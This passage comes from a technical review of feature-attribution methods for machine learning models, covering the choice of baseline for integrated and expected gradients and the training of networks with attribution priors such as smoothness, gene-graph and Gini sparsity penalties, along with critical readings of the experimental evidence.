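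Chen and colleagues show the difference on health survey records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its observational value was nonzero because it correlates with features the model uses. They suggest this could help detect bias, since a model may depend indirectly on a sensitive feature that its builders deliberately left out.

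For a rejected loan applicant, they recommend being true to the model. They trained a model to predict defaults using data from the lending site LendingClub, then set up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. They explain that this result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional value measures exactly how much the output changes when a feature moves to its mean.

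Biologists often use a model just to find causes. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. But they could get a similar benefit from interventional values by switching to an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes.

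This last result suggests that being true to the model is the better default. A loan applicant has to deal with the model the bank uses, whereas a researcher interested in the data can often choose a more suitable one. Chen and colleagues also consider being true to the model the best choice for most explanations. Its drawback is that it evaluates the model on impossible combinations of features. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still described the choice between the two approaches as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution, and they cited researchers who prefer the observational version for risk management.

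### Later tests of the baselines

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021), Haug, Zürn and colleagues repeated the comparison on five tabular datasets, including credit card transactions, spam emails and criminal records. They combined six baselines with four attribution methods, one of them integrated gradients, then replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured how much accuracy fell.

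Haug and colleagues also found no baseline that was best everywhere, but the ranking differed from the one for photographs. Uniform noise, among the best in the Distill tests, often did little or no better than a random control, as did the maximum distance baseline. Constant, blurred and Gaussian baselines did well, and so did samples of the training data. Haug and colleagues suspect that uniform noise produces records unlike any real ones. For example, a bank's largest transaction may be thousands of times its typical one, so a uniform draw from the full range would nearly always be unusually large. They had rescaled the continuous features to a mean of zero, so a constant baseline of zeros was the average record, which helps explain why it did well.

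The suspicion about matching baselines and tests was justified. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs by deletion, the test that replaces the top-ranked pixels first. Changing only the fill-in value, for instance from zeros to noise or local averages, reordered the methods. They also proved that this happens even in linear models, where filling in zeros makes integrated gradients and three other methods optimal, while adding uniform noise makes the plain gradient and SmoothGrad optimal.

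A model with two features shows why. Let $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ and let the input be $(0.1, 1)$. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by 0.3 for $x_1$ and by 1 for $x_2$, which are exactly the attributions from integrated gradients with an all-zeros baseline. Adding noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, in proportion to the gradients of 3 and 1. So $x_2$ is the more important feature in the first test, but $x_1$ is in the second. By the same reasoning, a test that replaces features with their averages favours expected gradients, so winning such a test is weak evidence that a method explains a model better.

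Picard and colleagues looked for a neutral fill-in value and found a trade-off: the values that removed the most information also produced the strangest images. The reverse test, insertion, starts from an image made entirely of fill-in values and adds the top-ranked pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable, but 80 per cent of the score came from images far from the training data, so the stability is poor evidence of reliability. Picard and colleagues propose using an artificial image, computed separately for each network, that leaves the network's second-to-last layer at zero. This improves the trade-off but does not remove it.

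More recent work confirms how much the baseline matters. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, replace the straight line from baseline to input with a path that brings in the image's broad structure before its fine detail. They tested three path methods with three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs. The score is the insertion result minus the deletion result, and higher is better:

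| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Guided integrated gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Each method has a different best baseline, so the baseline and path have to be chosen together. With a blurred baseline, the original method's score nearly doubles, closing more than three quarters of the gap to the new method's best result. Kim and colleagues followed custom in using a black baseline for integrated gradients in their main comparisons, and this may explain much of the apparent advantage of newer paths. The table doesn't include training images as baselines.

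Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, try to avoid choosing a baseline image. They define information as missing when the network gives every category the same probability. Their method changes the input in small steps that move the prediction towards this even split, and adds up the gradients along the way.

It had a better average than ten other methods, including expected gradients, on five of six networks in an insertion test that also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence. In the ordinary insertion and deletion tests, Blur IG, which follows a path of progressively sharper images, did best of the ten. Those tests removed information by blurring, which Martino and Tschiatschek suggest may have helped Blur IG. This is the same pattern as in the Distill article six years earlier.

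Martino and Tschiatschek's approach still involves choices about the input. The image at the end of the path depends on the step sizes and on a preference for smooth changes, without which the scores were worse. The model's prediction for that image may also fall short of equal probabilities. Equal probabilities are not always neutral. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a prediction of 50 per cent is alarming. They allow other reference predictions, and the disease's actual frequency would make more sense here. That would bring the method closer to expected gradients, whose reference point is the average prediction.

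## Training networks under attribution priors (from 2021)

An attribution can reveal that a network relies on the wrong features, but it doesn't correct the network. Erion and colleagues designed expected gradients with correction in mind. They add a penalty on the attributions to the quantity that training minimises, so the network has to predict well while using its features in a way the user considers sensible. They call this penalty an attribution prior:

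$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta; X, y) + \lambda\, \Omega\big(\Phi(\theta, X)\big)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for its ordinary prediction error on the inputs $X$ with correct answers $y$. $\Phi$ is a table with one attribution for each feature of each training example. The function $\Omega$ turns this table into a single number that grows as the attributions depart from what the user wants, and $\lambda$ sets how much that number counts. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where many penalties on a model's weights are equivalent to a prior belief about them, but here the belief is about the attributions.

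### Earlier penalties

Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez had introduced the idea in 2017. In their method, the user marks the features that shouldn't matter for each training example, and the penalty is the sum of those features' squared gradients. A network can depend heavily on a marked feature and still receive almost no penalty because of saturation. The user also has to know in advance which features are irrelevant.

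In 2019, Frederick Liu and Besim Avci trained networks with a penalty for differences between integrated gradients and target values. For a toxic-comment classifier, they set a target of 1 for known toxic words and 0 for words that name identity groups. Training took up to 30 times longer than usual, even though they adjusted only part of the network.

Laura Rieger and colleagues penalised scores from another method, contextual decomposition, which rates a chosen group of features as a whole. They reported that expected gradients was too slow and used too much memory for their skin cancer images. Erion and colleagues reran the experiment with Rieger's code and found the opposite when they trained the whole network. Contextual decomposition had been fast because Rieger's team froze most of the layers and computed the scores in advance. It remains a good choice for scoring a few groups of features,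 but scoring thousands of pixels separately would take thousands of extra passes through the network for every batch.

### One baseline per training step

Integrated gradients needs too many gradients per explanation to be practical as a penalty. The weights change at every training step, so the program must compute new attributions each time and then differentiate them to adjust the weights. Expected gradients needs only $k$ gradients per example, and Erion and colleagues report that $k = 1$ is enough.

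Each training step normally estimates the error's gradient from a small batch of examples. The estimate is noisy, but the noise averages out over thousands of steps. Lee and her colleagues expect the noise in the attributions to average out too. The batch also supplies the baselines. The program shifts the batch by one place and compares each example with its neighbour, so it doesn't need to load extra data.

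The averaging is imperfect because most penalties are not linear in the attributions. In the two-pixel detector described earlier, the left pixel's attribution is 0.375, so a penalty on its square should be about 0.14. With $k = 1$, the program squares each draw before averaging, and the squares average 0.33. The gap equals the variance of the draws, so more batches will not close it. Training therefore also pushes the network to make the draws more alike. This does no harm when the aim is for the network to ignore a feature, because every draw is zero once it does.

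That was the aim in the synthetic test where $k = 1$ converged fastest, so the test provides little evidence about other penalties. Of the three main experiments, only the image experiment used $k = 1$, while the gene experiment used 10 and the survival experiment used 100.

### Smoothness between neighbouring pixels

The image penalty adds up the differences between the attributions of adjacent pixels:

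$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i,j} \left|\phi^{\ell}_{i+1,j} - \phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\right| + \left|\phi^{\ell}_{i,j+1} - \phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\right|$$

where $\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}$ is the attribution of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of image $\ell$. Shrinking every attribution would lower this sum without changing any prediction, so the researchers first divided the attributions by their standard deviation.

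Lee and her colleagues trained networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. They trained each kind of model five times from different starting weights, then added Gaussian noise to the test images. On CIFAR-10 at high noise levels, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the unregularised one. A similar penalty on plain gradients did not achieve this.

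The attribution prior reduced accuracy on clean images from 0.93 to 0.85. The researchers had chosen the $\lambda$ that gave the smoothest attributions while keeping accuracy within 10 per cent of the unregularised model. When they tightened the limit to 1 per cent, accuracy was 0.925 against 0.930, but the gain in robustness became modest, and penalising plain gradients also gave a modest gain. The large advantage of expected gradients on CIFAR-10 therefore appeared only in a network that was eight percentage points less accurate. That loss might be acceptable for a camera that often takes noisy pictures, but not for most classifiers.

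The evidence from MNIST is inconsistent. The published paper reports that the expected gradients penalty made networks much more robust than the gradient penalty did, while the supplement to the November 2020 preprint describes the two as similar. Accuracy on clean digits was 0.984 with the expected gradients penalty, 0.989 with the gradient penalty and 0.993 with neither. On ImageNet, where the researchers fine-tuned an existing network, accuracy fell from 0.709 to 0.699 after one pass through the data, and to 0.674 after another quarter pass with the penalty doubled.

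To test whether the choice of baseline mattered, Erion and colleagues also trained with ordinary integrated gradients and with a single-baseline version of expected gradients. Most of the improvement over integrated gradients came from sampling a random position along the line between the baseline and the image, rather than from using many baselines. This may be because single random draws restrain the network's gradients at many points between images. Using many baselines did help the attributions highlight both the object and relevant parts of the background.

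### Similar attributions for related genes

The second experiment predicted how well drugs kill the cancer cells of patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Each of the 30,816 samples combined the gene activity of one of 218 patients with one of 145 drugs, and the target was the drug concentration needed to kill half of the cells. The researchers kept each patient's samples together when splitting the data, so the test measured predictions for new patients.

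The prior came from a published network of gene interactions in blood-forming stem cells. With $W_{i,j}$ as the strength of the link between genes $i$ and $j$, and $\bar{\phi}_i$ as the average size of gene $i$'s attribution over all samples, the penalty is

$$\Omega_{\text{graph}} = \sum_{i,j} W_{i,j}\left(\bar{\phi}_i - \bar{\phi}_j\right)^2$$

The penalty does not apply to differences in attribution between unrelated genes. The researchers first trained the network normally, then trained it for five more passes through the data, alternating between reducing the prediction error and reducing the penalty.

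Over ten retrainings, the penalised network explained significantly more of the variation in drug response than the unregularised one (t = 3.59, P = 0.002). The controls rule out several simpler explanations:

| Change to the unregularised network | P-value |
|---|---|
| Penalty with the real gene graph | 0.002 |
| Penalty with a randomised graph | 0.23 |
| Uniform penalty on all attributions | 0.12 |
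| Extra training without a penalty | 0.76 |

Applying the real graph to plain gradients didn't help significantly either. The comparison with the randomised graph is the best evidence in the paper that a prior can add real knowledge, because that graph had just as many links and only their positions were wrong. But the tests compare each network with the unregularised one, so a significant result for the real graph and a non-significant one for the random graph don't establish a difference between the two. The ten retrainings also reshuffled the same 218 patients, which violates the t-test's assumption of independence.

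The researchers also checked which biological pathways were over-represented among the most important genes, and found 155 with the prior and two without it. They acknowledge that much of this difference follows from the design, because an ordinary network may rely on one gene from a correlated group, while the penalty spreads credit across the group. The improved predictions are more convincing evidence for the prior, since the penalty doesn't guarantee them.

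### Sparse models from 100 patients

The third prior asks the network to rely on few features. Erion's doctoral thesis, *New AI Frameworks for Real-World Clinical Prediction* (2021), explains that this matters in medicine because datasets can be very small, and gives the example of alkaptonuria, a rare genetic disorder whose largest dataset covers 125 patients. Linear models often cope with small datasets by ignoring most features, but few methods could make neural networks do the same.

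The usual way to make a network rely on fewer features is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of its weights. But a feature with small weights can still be important, because later layers can amplify its effect. Applying L1 to attributions avoids this problem, but the penalty depends only on their total size, not on how many features share it. For example, models with average absolute attributions of $(4, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ both get a penalty of 4, although the first uses one feature and the second uses all four. A model with $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ would get a penalty of only 2, even though it also uses all four.

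Erion and colleagues used the Gini coefficient instead, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For $p$ features it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} \left|\bar{\phi}_i - \bar{\phi}_j\right|}{2p \sum_{i=1}^{p} \bar{\phi}_i}$$

For $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, six of the ordered pairs differ by 4 and the rest by 0, so the numerator is 24. The denominator is $2 \times 4 \times 4 = 32$, which gives $G = 0.75$. For $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, every difference is 0, so $G = 0$. The penalty is $-2G$, so training favours unequal values. The paper writes $n$ instead of $p$ in this formula, but elsewhere it uses $n$ for the number of samples. Dividing by the number of features, $p$, gives the standard coefficient.

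The researchers tested the prior on a US health survey of 13,000 people, using 118 features to predict who would be alive ten years later. They trained each network on only 100 people, used another 100 to choose the strength of the penalty, and tested on everyone else. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen person who died. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

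The Gini prior produced more accurate and sparser models than the L1 and sparse group lasso penalties on weights, the gradient penalties and the unregularised model (P below 10⁻⁴ for every comparison). In the supplement, a Gini penalty on gradients and an L1 penalty on expected gradients both did worse, so the Gini penalty and expected gradients each contributed.

These P-values show that the advantage was consistent, not that it was large. Against the closest of the other methods, an L1 penalty on all the weights, the t-statistic of 4.31 over 200 repeats implies an average lead of only about 0.3 standard deviations of the paired differences. L1 would therefore often have performed better on a single sample of 100 people. The samples also all came from one survey, so the result may not hold for a rare disease.

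### A cheaper route to the same penalty

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth repeated the survival experiment with different numbers of baselines in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021). Accuracy improved with more baselines, and expected gradients needed about 32 to match their own method, which uses one gradient.

The claim that $k = 1$ suffices depends on errors averaging out over many training steps. In Erion's survival experiment, all 100 training examples fitted into one batch and training lasted 100 passes, so there were only 100 steps, whereas an image network takes many thousands. The shortcut may therefore be least reliable on small datasets, where the sparsity prior is most useful, though using more baselines there takes little compute.

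Hesse's method changes the network so that integrated gradients becomes easy to compute. Each layer of a network normally adds a constant, called a bias. If a designer removes these constants and uses common components such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, then doubling the input doubles the output: $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for any $\alpha \geq 0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ shows that the gradient at $\alpha x$ is the same as at $x$. It is constant along the whole line from zero to the input, so there is nothing to average:

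$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, 0) = x_i\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Such a network can't saturate along this line. It could not represent $\min(x, 1)$, for example, whose slope changes at 1.

Removing the biases reduced accuracy on ImageNet only slightly. The share of photographs with the right label among the top five predictions fell from 92.6 to 91.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and by less than a percentage point for two older networks. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training ResNet-50 with expected gradients and 32 baselines would take about 130 times as long as with their method.

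However, the baseline has to be zero, so features whose value is zero again get no attribution. With more than 32 baselines, expected gradients was slightly more accurate on the survival task, which Hesse and colleagues attribute to their method's fixed baseline and lack of bias terms. For a large network, the saving in computation probably matters more than this difference in accuracy, provided that zero is a sensible baseline.

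### Corrected maps and better predictions

Attribution priors are often meant to stop networks from using shortcuts, such as marks that show which hospital took an X-ray. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether moving attributions to the correct part of an image makes a network work better on new data.

They built two X-ray datasets with a misleading pattern. In the first, 90 per cent of the training images showing an enlarged heart came from one hospital system, and the pattern was reversed in the test images. The second linked pneumonia to the direction from which the X-ray was taken in the same way. Masks marked the relevant area, using a circle that excluded the edges of the image for the heart task and boxes around the signs of disease for pneumonia.

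Two of the training methods, GradMask and Ross's 2017 penalty, penalise gradients outside the mask. Two others train the network to keep its internal activations the same when the pixels outside the mask are shuffled, either directly or by training a second network to detect the difference. The simplest method trains on shuffled images. The table gives averages over ten runs on the reversed test images. "Overlap" measures how well the integrated gradients maps matched the masks, from 0 to 1.

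| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Direct activation penalty | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Second network | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross's penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, the method that predicted best had the worst overlap, while GradMask improved the overlap but predicted no better than chance. Two other ways of computing the maps also showed no reliable link between accuracy and overlap on the X-rays. Accuracy and overlap did rise together on an artificial task of counting crosses, where the shortcut was a box in the corner of the image.

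Viviano and colleagues suggest that misleading features may also lie inside the masks. The direction of an X-ray changes how the lungs look, so a network can rely only on the masked region and still learn a misleading feature. They didn't test expected gradients, and a penalty that avoids saturation might do better than the two gradient penalties. But a better attribution method wouldn't prevent shortcuts inside the mask. The results are stronger evidence against judging a prior by its maps than against the gene and survival experiments, which measured predictions on new patients.

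### Attribution targets and object masks since 2025

Recent work has mostly returned to specifying which features a network should use. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) does this with RoBERTa, a small language model trained to sort short requests by purpose. The model learns to match its integrated gradients to a target score for each word. One source of targets is LIME, which masks words and measures the effect on a larger model's prediction. LIME tends to highlight words that similar categories share, such as "alarm" in requests to set an alarm and to check one. The researchers therefore produced a second set of scores by also giving the larger model the full list of categories, so that the scores would favour words that distinguish the categories. The hybrid version combines both sets with integrated gradients from a first round of training.

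With five training examples per category, accuracy rose on all three datasets:

| Targets | HWU64 | Banking77 | Clinc150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.56 | 74.04 | 87.99 |
| Integrated gradients only | 77.04 | 79.09 | 89.58 |
| Hybrid | 79.09 | 78.63 | 89.69 |

On two of the datasets, using the model's own earlier attributions worked about as well as using the hybrid. Those attributions contain no outside knowledge, so part of the benefit may come from constraining the model. With all the training data, the hybrid raised accuracy on Banking77 only from 92.63 to 93.51 per cent. It raised accuracy much more on deliberately misleading requests, from 70.29 to 84.97 per cent. However, the researchers had chosen the misleading keywords with their own attribution method, and this may favour models trained on that method's scores.

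In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers using outlines of the object in each photograph. Their method divides the photograph into 50 regions and searches for the few that best preserve the prediction when kept and most reduce it when removed. It penalizes the network if the top-ranked region lies outside the object. Lower-ranked regions outside the object add to the penalty only if they strengthen the prediction. Because the search is slow, it runs only at every tenth training step, and the penalty applies only to images that the network already classifies correctly and confidently.

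Across three networks and two datasets, average accuracy rose from 64.2 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning to 68.6 per cent with the attribution penalty. Two controls used the same outlines without attributions. One of them, which randomly removed the background during training, reached 67.6 per cent, more than three quarters of the gain. At least one of the controls beat the attribution penalty in three of the six comparisons. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the outlines, with the penalty adding less. In a single run, one network trained with the penalty lost much less accuracy under noise than its fine-tuned counterpart, but another lost more.

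Chen, Sun and colleagues also trained an AI agent to tap the right button on Android screens, using 936 tasks. With the attribution penalty, the agent succeeded 89.2 per cent of the time, against 84.6 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning and 87.7 per cent for reinforcement learning that rewarded correct taps. Each figure comes from one training run, and the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 65 tasks, which would make the penalty's advantage over fine-tuning three correct taps. Reinforcement learning improved the taps but made the attributions match the target buttons less often, another case in which performance improved without better-looking attributions.
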